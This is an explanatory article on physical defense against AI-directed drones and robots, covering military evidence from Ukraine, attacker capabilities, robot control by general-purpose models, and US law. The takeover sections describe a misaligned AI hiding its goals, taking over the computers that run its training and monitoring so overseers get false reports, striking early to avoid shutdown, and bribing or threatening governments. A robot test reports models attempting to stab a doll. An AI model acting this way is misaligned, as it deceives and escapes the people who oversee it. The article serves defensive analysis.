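# Physical defense against drones and robots directed by AI

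## Drones, robots and the layers of a defense

Physical defense against drones and robots directed by AI means stopping the machines or limiting the damage they do, regardless of what software directs them. In an AI-directed attack, software rather than a human operator chooses the routes, targets or timing. The attack may come from a misuser, meaning a person, group or state that deliberately uses AI to do harm, or from a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

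Most AI safety work acts on the AI itself, through training, testing and limits on who may use it. Physical defense would still be useful if all of that failed. A concrete wall takes the same blast whether a terrorist, an army or a misaligned AI sent the drone, so good enough defenses might protect people from all three. Whether defenses can be that good is an open question, and most of the evidence comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. By 2025 drones accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the front-line targets engaged there, according to the KSE Institute (2025), a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, and Ukraine alone could build up to 10 million drones a year. Humans command both sides, so the war is good evidence of how machines and defenses perform but much weaker evidence of how an AI would use them.

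### The machines

The smallest drones in wide military use are quadcopters, battery-powered aircraft with four rotors that can hover. Armies use them mainly for reconnaissance, and many are ordinary consumer models. According to the KSE Institute, reconnaissance drones with several rotors typically cruise at 45 to 65 km/h, fly for 30 to 50 minutes and operate within 8 to 10 km of their crew.

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is usually a quadcopter too, but its pilot steers by the view from its camera and most often flies it into the target. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers adapted the first ones from racing drones in 2022. Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine's $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) that a basic model can fly about 19 km before its battery runs out, and that the record 110 km flight took an upgraded drone. The technology site TechRadar lists the basic model's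 cruising speed as 60 to 100 km/h and its flight time with a payload as 20 minutes.

One-way attack drones are small airplanes that destroy themselves on their targets. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran-2. It is about 3.5 meters long, weighs 200 kg, flies at roughly 180 km/h and carries 20 to 50 kg over 1,000 to 2,500 km, according to *Shahed-131 and 136* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Analysts put its price at $20,000 to $50,000. Its technology is mostly ordinary, and Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) compares the motor to a small motorcycle's. Newer Russian versions with jet engines reach about 500 km/h, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The first version of Russia's Molniya, a much smaller fixed-wing drone, reportedly cost about $300 and flew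 30 to 40 km, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

Ground robots are slower than aerial drones and carry more. Most are low tracked or wheeled vehicles that haul ammunition and food forward and bring the wounded back. They typically carry 200 to 300 kg under fire. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) reports that they had carried out 66,300 missions since the start of that year. Combat models are the smallest group among the more than 22,000 robots the ministry had ordered for 2026, according to its *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). Speed, range and load vary widely. The Dignitas Fund lists one electric robot that travels at 7 km/h for up to 40 km and another vehicle that does 60 km/h over 400 km with a load of 770 kg. The defense publisher Janes records a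 maker's claim of 100 km/h for a third. Some ground robots cost $30,000 to $40,000, as much as dozens of FPV drones.

Driverless cars and trucks differ from all of these in weight and ownership. A car weighs a ton or more and moves at road speed, so it can do harm without carrying a weapon, and it already drives among the people a defense would protect. Humanoid robots are roughly the size of a person and walk at about a person's pace. Their speed and strength matter less than their ability to fit through doors and handle tools made for human hands. The war in Ukraine has so far produced little evidence about either class, so conclusions about robots in cities rest more on reasoning than on experience and deserve less confidence than conclusions about drones over a front line.

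### Who steers, and what the radio link does

People still control most military drones and ground robots over a radio link, which carries commands out and the camera's picture back. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls this link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most of them crash or drift off course when it is cut. Remote control is also labor-intensive. According to the paper, a single FPV strike takes a team of three to six, including the pilot, the engineer who prepares the payload and the commander who approves the attack.

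*Countering the Swarm* (2025), a study by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, explains how the link helps a defender. A simple receiver can pick up the signal and warn that a drone is near. Better equipment can locate the drone and sometimes the pilot, and a jammer can drown out the signal so that the drone turns for home or crashes. None of these methods works against a drone that flies without a link.

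A missing radio link doesn't prove that a machine is autonomous, though. Some FPV drones have a human pilot who controls them through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. The early Shaheds had no link at all and followed a route programmed before launch. According to CSIS, in the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting Gerans, its version of the Shahed, with radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, and operators can now watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. Designers add or drop the link depending on the other side's jamming, and drones are not moving steadily from piloting toward autonomy.

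Automatic guidance in the last stretch lies between the two. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the target in view and steers the final approach, even if jamming breaks the link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which sells a module of this kind, treats it as the lowest of five levels, followed by automatic bombing, automatic choice of targets, automatic navigation and full autonomy. The trade site DroneXL (2026) stresses that a person still picks every target at the first level, and Ukraine has deliberately left that choice to people for its long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas. The software can be quite crude. According to Bondar, the software in the Molniya follows whatever stands out and moves, and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

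Even crude automatic guidance seems to make drone strikes succeed more often. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that automatic navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and the standard of precision was loose. But even if the true gain was half as large, a jammer that reaches only a short distance around a vehicle would lose much of its value, because the drone would no longer need its pilot by the time it came within range.

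The US Defense Department's directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets without further human help. The likeliest example of a fully autonomous weapon so far is a Russian drone called the V2U. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication, only sensors and a computer able to run image-recognition software. Observers had also seen such drones fly in groups of six or seven and pick their own targets. Bondar concludes from this that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

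The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was steering, but little can be inferred from it about how well the software chooses. Bondar and Mande wrote later, in the mid-2026 paper, that no one had yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia had come closest. The two judgments are compatible if the later one uses a stricter definition of autonomy, as it appears to, in which a machine receives only a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of attack for itself. The V2U probably meets the Pentagon's definition but not the stricter one.

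Ground robots are further from autonomy than drones because they have to cope with mud, craters and wreckage. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored automatic navigation for them. By late 2026 one Ukrainian robot had covered almost 20 km with nobody steering, on a route its crew had scanned with a laser beforehand (Mukhina, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, 2026). The manufacturer Tencore says its software has driven robots along a 17-hour route at the front. It calls this a world first, but *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) notes that in November the company had said only "maybe" and had named no unit. Neither report describes a robot choosing whom to attack.

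An AI can direct a machine without being on board. A program on a distant computer could assign targets to hundreds of drones, or replace the human pilot who flies one by radio. Bondar and Mande want the US military to count targeting software of that kind as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Where the AI runs matters to the defender because an AI that steers from a distance depends on the same radio link as a human pilot, and a jammer works equally well on both. Jamming fails only when the machine can finish its attack alone.

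### The layers

No single measure stops every drone, so defenders use several layers. The outermost layer, prevention, is the only one that works before there is a hostile drone or robot to stop. It includes any measure that keeps attackers from getting machines, explosives or capable software, or from taking over other people's robots.

Detection comes next. Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers each miss something. Pettyjohn and Campbell say detection is often the hardest step, because small drones fly low and slow and air-defense radars were built to find fast jets at high altitude. Detection is also the first step in what soldiers call the kill chain, in which defenders find the drone, locate it, confirm that it is hostile, track it, stop it and check that it has stopped. They usually have to do all of this within minutes.

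Defenders can stop a drone electronically or physically. Electronic defense jams or deceives the drone's radio link or satellite navigation, and it can still partly work against drones that fly without a pilot. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic defense neutralized nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks, according to CSIS. Physical interception destroys the drone in the air with guns, missiles, lasers or interceptor drones, which are cheap drones built to destroy other drones.

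Some drones will get through anyway. On October 17, 2023, Iranian-backed militias sent two one-way attack drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. American troops shot one down, but the other, though damaged, reached the base and injured several of them. Air defenders call such a drone a leaker. Passive defense limits the damage from leakers without stopping the attacker. It includes nets, concrete, camouflage, decoys, spare equipment and not keeping everything in one place. The last layer is recovery, which means treating the injured, repairing what broke and running on spares in the meantime.

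A made-up example shows why losing one layer matters so much. Suppose 100 drones approach, jamming diverts half of them, and interceptors destroy four fifths of the rest, so 10 arrive. If autonomy lets the drones ignore the jamming, the interceptors face 100 targets instead of 50, and 20 arrive even if the interceptors' success rate holds. That rate may well fall, since crews and ammunition run short. Autonomy shifts work from the cheap electronic layer to the layers that have to hit the drones or withstand a hit.

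The area a defense covers is separate from the number of layers it has. Point defense protects one site or vehicle, such as a power station with its own guns and nets, while area defense protects many sites across a region. High-power microwave weapons, which disable a drone's electronics with a pulse of energy, reach only a few kilometers, and Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a single large airbase would need several. Fighter aircraft can intercept a drone hundreds of miles from its target. Ukraine has built an area defense largely from cheap parts, using microphones spread across its cell towers to detect Shahed drones and guide mobile gun teams toward them.

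Area defense gives defenders more time than point defense. A Shahed covers 3 km a minute, so if the first sensor to detect it is 30 km from the target, the defenders have ten minutes. Against one of the jet versions, they have less than four. Sensors at the site itself may not detect an FPV drone until it is 2 km away, which leaves 72 seconds if it flies at 100 km/h. Area defense also covers places that nobody thought to protect, but somebody, nearly always a government, has to pay for the whole region. A single owner can afford point defense, but it protects nothing beyond the fence, and a drone with a range of 1,000 km can reach a great many sites that have no defense of their own.

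## Deciding which attacks to prepare for

Nobody can prepare for every attack, so a defender must choose the largest one it plans to withstand. Nuclear regulators call this a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to hold off, including their number, skills and equipment. American rules set an upper limit by not requiring the owner of a nuclear plant to protect it from a foreign enemy, since that is the government's job. Drones make this limit harder to set, because a criminal and an army can fly the same model.

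Rough judgments about what each kind of attacker could bring look like this:

| Attacker | Money | Machines at once | Skill | Patience | Willingness to lose machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone misuser | Thousands of dollars | One to a few | What one person can learn or get from an AI | Weeks or months | High, but there are no replacements |
| Organized group | Up to millions | Dozens, or more with a state's help | A few specialists | Months or years | High while supplies last |
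| State | Billions | Hundreds or thousands | Whole industries and armies | Years | High for cheap drones |
| Misaligned AI | None at first, perhaps a great deal later | Whatever it can get | Strong in software, weak so far at handling objects | Unknown | Probably very high |

A basic FPV drone costs about $500, so money limits a lone attacker less than it once did. They still lack explosives, practice and helpers, and probably get only one attempt. A group can try again, and a sponsor may supply what the group cannot buy. The militias that attacked al-Asad in 2023 sent only two drones, but Iran backed them. A state can send far more, but the threat of retaliation against its cities, economy and leaders may deter it.

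That threat may not work on a misaligned AI. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman argues that training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so the goals that survive training probably don't include much concern for any single copy. Such an AI might accept losing its robots, and even most of its copies, as long as some copies remained.

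People who might misuse a drone also far outnumber states willing to start a war. A stadium could reasonably prepare for a handful of drones and leave an attack by hundreds to the armed forces, but a power grid within range of a hostile state would need to prepare for the larger attack too.

### What AI adds to an attack

The number of trained people limits most drone attacks. If one FPV strike takes a team of three to six, as CSIS found, a group of twelve can carry out two to four strikes at a time. Once software does the flying, the limit is the number of machines. Ukraine has pursued autonomy because it is short of soldiers, and Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) that machines increasingly hold its front line. Autonomy could matter even more to a lone attacker, who has no team. It also removes a chance to stop the attack early, since any accomplice might talk to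 the police.

AI can also remove the drone's radio link, so the defender can no longer jam it. Automatic guidance is past the trial stage in Ukraine. Dozens of Ukrainian units use an AI-guided drone from The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), and Russia has its own AI-enabled drones. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) that the use of such drones was growing and warned that jamming might become ineffective. However, in September 2026 the Ukrainian agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that the software could not yet fully replace the operator.

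Estimates of AI's benefit vary enormously. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he sells the product and didn't say how he arrived at the number. The success rates CSIS collected imply that AI makes each drone roughly four to eight times as effective. A defender using the CSIS range would still have to treat 20 guided drones as about 100 of the older kind.

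There is less evidence that software can coordinate many machines. Russia's V2Us are the main example, but flying in a group doesn't prove that the drones divided up the targets among themselves. Human crews can also time their drones to arrive together. Software would make this cheaper and allow larger groups, and it could send the remaining drones to new targets as others were lost. A defender should probably expect small coordinated groups now and treat coordinated groups of hundreds as a possibility with little direct evidence.

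Faster planning is the hardest of these advantages to measure. An AI could compare thousands of routes, or study why the last attack failed and change the next one within minutes. NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks AI might be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027, though this is a forecast by the leader of a country at war. Civilian experiments provide more direct evidence of how quickly an AI can prepare unfamiliar equipment.

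### General-purpose models at the controls

Military guidance software does one job and takes skilled engineers to build. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, are available to almost anyone. If these models can run robots, someone planning an attack no longer needs an engineer, and a misaligned model might not need one either.

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran in August 2025 with a four-legged robot and a beach ball. The company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and let only one use Claude. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. The sample was small, with only two teams working for a single day, and the Claude model of that time could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

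Ten months later a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other. The model still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but could not correct its aim well enough as the ball rolled.

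Progress sped up in the autumn of 2026. Earlier models had mostly given broad instructions to specialized software, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and factory tasks and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal, but none could reliably load a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

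Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best general-purpose model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach nine in ten within a year if the pace of improvement since September continued, or about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher estimate is based on only three months of progress, so the lower one seems the safer forecast, though defenders can almost certainly expect some improvement.

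Vehicles leave less time for slow corrections. Darth Sahara's *Учёные «посадили за руль Toyota» флагманские ИИ-модели* (2026) reports that researchers let leading models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a slow course in an empty parking lot. Most attempts ended at the first turn, and only one model reached the finish. Gorpynich's *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (2026) notes that a drone also has to make most decisions within milliseconds. Williams found that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run on board a robot.

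A large model that steers a drone directly is slow and needs a connection, which a defender can jam. These weaknesses matter little if a small program on board does the steering instead. The large model could choose the targets, plan the routes and prepare the software before launch, and the drones would then fly without a connection to jam. The slowness of today's large models therefore protects well against improvised attacks but poorly against prepared ones.

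Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may not stop a lone misuser. The evaluation firm Robocurve tested this training in September 2026 by giving three models control of real robot arms and asking them to perform five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll. The requests were in plain language with no attempt to trick the models, according to Leong's *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (2026). GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 percent of trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80 percent. They completed 62 and 34 percent respectively, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026).

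Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. From these figures, Claude appears to have refused one of the five tasks every time and attempted the other four every time. It would be unwise to count a model's refusal as one of the layers that protect a site, even though the test may exaggerate the danger. A model might stab a doll and still refuse to hurt a person, and developers can train later models to refuse more often.

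### Four ways to get hardware

An AI has no body, so it needs machines to attack anyone physically. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post about how AI systems might overpower humanity, describes several routes, which can be grouped into four: buying or building machines, paying or deceiving people, hijacking other people's machines, and being given command of machines by their owners. Each route gets around different defenses.

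An AI that bought or built its own machines would first need money, which it might earn by trading or steal online. The safeguards that companies build into their own fleets would be useless against these machines, because no other owner could switch them off. The AI would still face checks on explosives and unusually large orders, and it would need someone to sign for deliveries. Factories are also slow to build and hard to hide.

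This is one reason an AI might pay or deceive people. Shulman suggests that it could contact criminals electronically and hire them under false pretenses, and Cold Takes adds that human allies could hold property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice. A seller who checked the buyer would find an ordinary customer. Accomplices could also bring drones close to a target, inside the ring of distant sensors that gives an area defense its warning time. But people can get caught, change their minds or ask too many questions, so ordinary police work remains useful. Guns and nets at the site also work just as well against drones brought in this way. Shulman also doubts that the method scales, since stealing even tens of billions of dollars would not pay for an army the size of a nation's.

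An attacker can hijack a machine without buying anything or having an accomplice. Hijacked machines are also harder to detect, because a delivery robot or a driverless car looks the same whoever controls it. Guards may not realize that it is hostile until it does something wrong, and it may already be inside the fence. The defenses that still work are good computer security, a switch that cuts the power without going through the software, and barriers strong enough to stop a car. RAND, an American policy institute, has studied hijacked robots as a separate problem. Most hijacked civilian machines would carry no explosives, which limits the harm each could do, although a car can kill without them.

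The fourth way is for companies and armies to put an AI in command of their robots, drones or weapons, which they may do because it does the job better or more cheaply than people. This avoids nearly every defense, because the AI doesn't need to buy anything or break in, and no outsider approaches the site. The AI may even run the radar and interceptors that are supposed to stop an attack. Concrete, distance and any weapons the AI doesn't control still work. The owner's strongest protection is to decide in advance how much control to give the AI and to keep some defenses separate from it.

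Preparing only for strangers' drones protects a defender fairly well against the first two ways, partly against hijacking, and hardly at all against an AI already in command. The last gap matters little against a lone person misusing AI, who is unlikely to be given command of an army's drones, but it could be decisive against a misaligned AI.

### A slow build-up or an early strike

People who study AI takeover commonly consider two ways it might happen. In one, a slow build-up, developers release an AI that seems to work well, and companies, governments and armed forces come to depend on it. The AI hides its real goals while it gradually gains influence over factories and robots. It attacks only when it can strike quickly enough to break human resistance, including the military's chain of command.

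An early strike could come from a weaker AI, during its development or soon after. Such an AI might work much faster than people and be far better at hacking, but no better at long-term planning. It would have no robot army and would have to use existing weaknesses. It might attack power, banking and communications networks, blackmail people for money, and pay or threaten them to build machines. Its immediate aim would probably be to create enough chaos to survive and gather resources.

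Even a clever AI might strike before it is sure to win. If it expects its developers to shut it down or replace it within months, it may prefer a small chance of success to none. It may also overestimate its own strength, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Shulman similarly argues that competition between AIs might lead some to act early, because a later generation would otherwise take their place.

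Shulman's main account is a detailed version of the slow build-up. In his view, the decisive loss comes early and in software. AIs take over the computers that run their own training and monitoring, so their developers keep receiving good reports after the safeguards have stopped working. Rival governments, which distrust one another and fear falling behind, then themselves authorize a rapid expansion of robot factories and automated forces. Eventually a government gives an order to its largely automated military, and the order isn't carried out. It makes little difference whether the robots were built as weapons, because AI would already be running the factories.

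Shulman also describes what AIs might do if they could not wait that long. They could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in exchange for land, workers and factories. They could threaten to use biological weapons if anyone destroyed their servers, and build robots while governments hesitated. Patel objects that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replies that the AI could combine bribes, threats and skilled argument, and could tell each government that a rival would accept if it refused. That reply is strongest where governments already distrust each other, and it assumes the AI can make its promises believable.

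Physical defense has much better prospects against an early strike than against an attack that follows a long build-up. An early strike would rely on machines that already exist, probably in limited numbers and poorly coordinated. The sensors, guns, barriers and police work that protect against human misusers would also help against it. After a long build-up, the attacker could command more machines than the defender, and the defender's own equipment might be among them. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, describes such a build-up, in which AIs gain a robot economy before they turn on people. How long a build-up would take depends on how quickly anyone can make robots.

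### How fast factories can make robots

Drones are already plentiful, while humanoid robots are still rare. Ukraine alone has an estimated wartime capacity of 10 million drones a year. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR put current humanoid production at thousands or tens of thousands and reasoned from a figure of 10,000 a year. On these numbers, Ukraine could build about a thousand drones for every humanoid made worldwide.

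Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could keep itself running without any people. That would take robots that can dig mines, repair power stations, make computer chips and build more robots. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years, and his guess is 50. He thinks there is no working prototype yet with a person's physical abilities, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

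Simple arithmetic shows that his range is reasonable. If factories made 10,000 humanoids in the first year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, even if none ever broke down. If output tripled every year, the total would be nearly 100 million after nine years. To reach 100 million in two or three years, output would have to grow more than tenfold every year.

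Lee bases his case partly on earlier disappointments. Small delivery robots worked well on one university campus six years before the debate, and they still aren't everywhere. Driverless cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly about a decade ago, but the last 1 percent took years. He also stresses repairs, since a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth owning. Cotra replies that robots' main weakness is their software rather than their bodies. If that is right, better AI could make existing robots useful and give companies a strong reason to build many more.

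The tests from late 2026 partly support both Cotra and Lee. Cotra would expect the rapid improvement that Playground measured. The failures with dishes and laundry fit Lee's view that walking is easy for robots and handling objects is hard, although a failure in simulation doesn't show whether the hand or the software caused it. Ukraine's drone industry also shows that production can grow much faster in a war than it did for delivery robots. Volunteers were adapting racing drones in 2022, and within about three years the country could make millions. But an FPV drone only has to work for one flight of about 20 minutes, while a robot that replaces a miner has to work for years.

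The shortage of humanoid robots might restrain a patient AI that wants to survive, because killing or driving away the people who run power stations and chip factories would destroy the AI too. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She worries about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced people might then be enough to keep an AI running. Lee doubts that it will fall that far, since even highly automated mines and cable networks need somebody on site when something unusual happens.

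None of this restrains a person misusing AI, who doesn't need to replace the world's workers, or an AI that attacks early because it misjudges its chances. Either could do serious harm with drones, cars and hired people. In late 2026 a defender therefore has much better reason to prepare for many cheap drones and a few hijacked vehicles than for an army of humanoids. That could change within a few years, and it would be fairly easy to watch for warning signs in how many humanoids factories ship each year, what they cost, and how long they work before they need repair.

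## Preventing attacks and defending civilian places within the law

The drones that a defender has most reason to expect are cheap ones that people also buy for photography, farming and sport. Few governments would ban them outright, so prevention focuses on the explosives, the parts, the buyer and anyone who knows about a planned attack.

### Explosives, parts and sales

Governments control explosives more tightly than anything else an armed drone needs. The United States requires a federal license or permit to buy commercial explosives. The European Union bars the public from buying certain chemicals at high concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. These rules work best against an untrained person acting alone, who has to obtain a dangerous substance without alarming a seller or getting injured. They hardly affect a state, which makes its own explosives,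 or a group that a state supplies. They also don't help against a hijacked car, or a drone that endangers an airliner just by being in its path.

Tracing parts mostly helps after an attack. Investigators can read serial numbers in the wreckage and ask the manufacturer who bought the parts, which may lead them to the attacker before a second attempt. Tracing works less well against a state with many suppliers. Despite sanctions, investigators have found foreign electronics in Russia's Geran drones throughout the war, because the same components go into civilian products.

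Sellers can also check a customer's identity and question orders that make no sense. That might expose a group trying to buy hundreds of drones, but a small attack costs too little for the purchases to stand out. In June 2026 American prosecutors charged several men with plotting a drone attack on a martial arts event at the White House. According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, one of them wrote that "$1300 gets us the drones and the charges". Another allegedly supplied a 3D printer for making drones, and a shop that sells printers has even less reason to suspect a customer than one that sells drones.

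### Registration and broadcast identification

In the United States, owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and most registered drones must broadcast a signal called Remote ID. The signal gives the drone's identity and position and the location of the pilot or the takeoff point, so the police can find the pilot. The European Union has similar rules.

The people caught this way are mainly careless hobbyists, and there are many of them. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, a study of drone defense at the 2026 World Cup, reports 145 incursions at eight American venues in the opening days. By early July the FBI had seized more than 500 drones, very few of them from anyone malicious. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes one man who faced charges, a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston.

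An attacker has no reason to broadcast its drone's identity. Broadcast identification still helps a little, because once the police can account for most of the drones in the sky, they can give more attention to one that isn't broadcasting. But that drone may just be an old or very light model, so the missing signal alone is poor evidence of an attack.

### Police intelligence

The alleged White House plot shows how much prevention can depend on reports from people who know a suspect. The group began communicating around March 2026, and its more serious members moved to an encrypted app. The police learned of the plan when the parents of one member, a 19-year-old in Ohio, told them about his weapons purchases and online activity, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. The FBI says it became aware of the threat on June 10, four days before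 the event. It had arrested seven men by June 21.

No court had tested these accusations when the department published them. It is also unclear how close the group came to an attack. The complaints against the first five men describe no confirmed explosive drone (DroneXL, 2026), and the group was far smaller than its own plan required.

That plan called for five teams of three, each with a drone operator. One man allegedly received $100 for gas to drive from California to Washington to pick up an operator. If software had flown the drones, the group would have needed five fewer people and one fewer cross-country trip, and fewer families could have noticed something. Police intelligence works well against groups whose members talk, less well against someone acting alone, and sometimes not at all against a professional intelligence service.

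### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, after more than a year and a half of planning, Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with small FPV drones launched from inside Russia. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukrainian agents smuggled in about 150 drones and hid them in truckloads of prefabricated houses. Russian drivers took the trucks close to the bombers' bases. The agents left Russia before the launch, and pilots in Ukraine flew the drones remotely.

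117 drones took off toward four bases. Dyagilevo is 470 km from Ukraine, Ivanovo is 700 km, Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 km, and Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km. A fifth truck was heading for Ukrainka, in the Far East, but exploded on the way. It was probably carrying most of the drones that never flew.

The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* puts the damage at 41 aircraft destroyed and more than $7 billion. Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that Russia's Defense Ministry acknowledged the attack and some damage. But the ministry claimed to have repelled the drones in three of the five regions.

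Independent evidence supports a much lower number than Ukraine's. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts 11 bombers and one cargo plane destroyed, based on officials' statements and analysts' study of images. American officials estimated that about ten aircraft were destroyed. More were hit than destroyed. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* cites one group of analysts who counted strikes on 22 or 23 aircraft and another who saw attacks on 25 in Ukraine's video. The Insider's best estimate is that 12 to 14 bombers, about a fifth of those fit for combat, were out of service at least temporarily.

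All the confirmed losses were at Belaya and Olenya, the two bases where Russia admitted damage to aircraft. But Russia's claim about Ivanovo is doubtful, because CEPA, a Washington research institute, lists two damaged radar planes of the type based there. Even by the lower count, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones, and Russia no longer makes most of these planes.

Russia's long-range defenses did not help because the drones never crossed them. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, says those defenses had become good at stopping larger drones flying in from Ukraine, which was one reason to launch small ones close to the bases. One truck stopped about 7 km from Belaya, a flight of four to seven minutes for a basic FPV drone. CSIS found that the air-defense systems at the bases could not detect or intercept such small, low-flying targets in time. Border guards and road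 police had the best chance to prevent the attack, but the trucks passed Russian security controls unnoticed.

Russia then moved many of its bombers farther from Ukraine, mainly to Ukrainka. The fifth truck was meant to reach that base, which had escaped attack by luck and not because of its distance from Ukraine. The Insider estimates that the move lengthened a typical mission from four or five hours of flying to 23. It did not reduce the attacks on Ukraine, which rose from about 90 missiles and drones a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August.

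Humans, not AI, directed the Spiderweb attack, and Borsari credits its success to their planning and deception. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the pilots aim, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. An AI planner could still copy the attack's use of people who didn't know they were taking part. The truck drivers thought they were delivering houses, so the threat of prison could not have deterred them. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that one driver died when the fifth truck exploded and that the other four spent more than 15 months in detention. A Moscow court released them in September 2026, after prosecutors conceded that they had insufficient evidence, but the case remained open.

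### Who may stop a drone over a city

In the United States, anyone may watch the sky with a camera, but equipment that reads a drone's radio signals can break wiretapping law. Jamming a drone or shooting it down is illegal for private citizens and companies. Until December 2025, it was also illegal for state and local police, and only a few federal agencies had the power. Those agencies could not meet the demand. According to CSIS, stadiums and other venues had asked for federal help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times.

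Congress changed this with the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense act for 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025) describes it as letting state and local authorities track and stop drones that pose credible threats to certain places and events. Police and prison officers must first complete training and receive federal certification, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert*, a bulletin for airport executives. Owners of stadiums and power stations do not get this power under the act and still have to call the police.

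The detailed rules took effect on July 1, 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they create two levels of authority:

- Officers who pass an online course may detect and track drones and warn their pilots. They may not do more than that, even in an emergency.
- Officers who train in person at the FBI's center in Alabama may also disable, seize or take control of a drone.

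An agency that plans to stop drones must notify the FBI at least 30 days ahead and submit a plan a week before it starts. It must also coordinate with the aviation regulator, tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its equipment, and report to the federal government afterwards. Deliberately skipping these steps can bring a fine of up to $100,000. Equipment that transmits radio signals also needs approval from the communications regulator, which issued a broad temporary approval in July, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). This schedule is workable for a football match or a permanent guard at a power station, but much less so for a sudden threat to an ordinary street.

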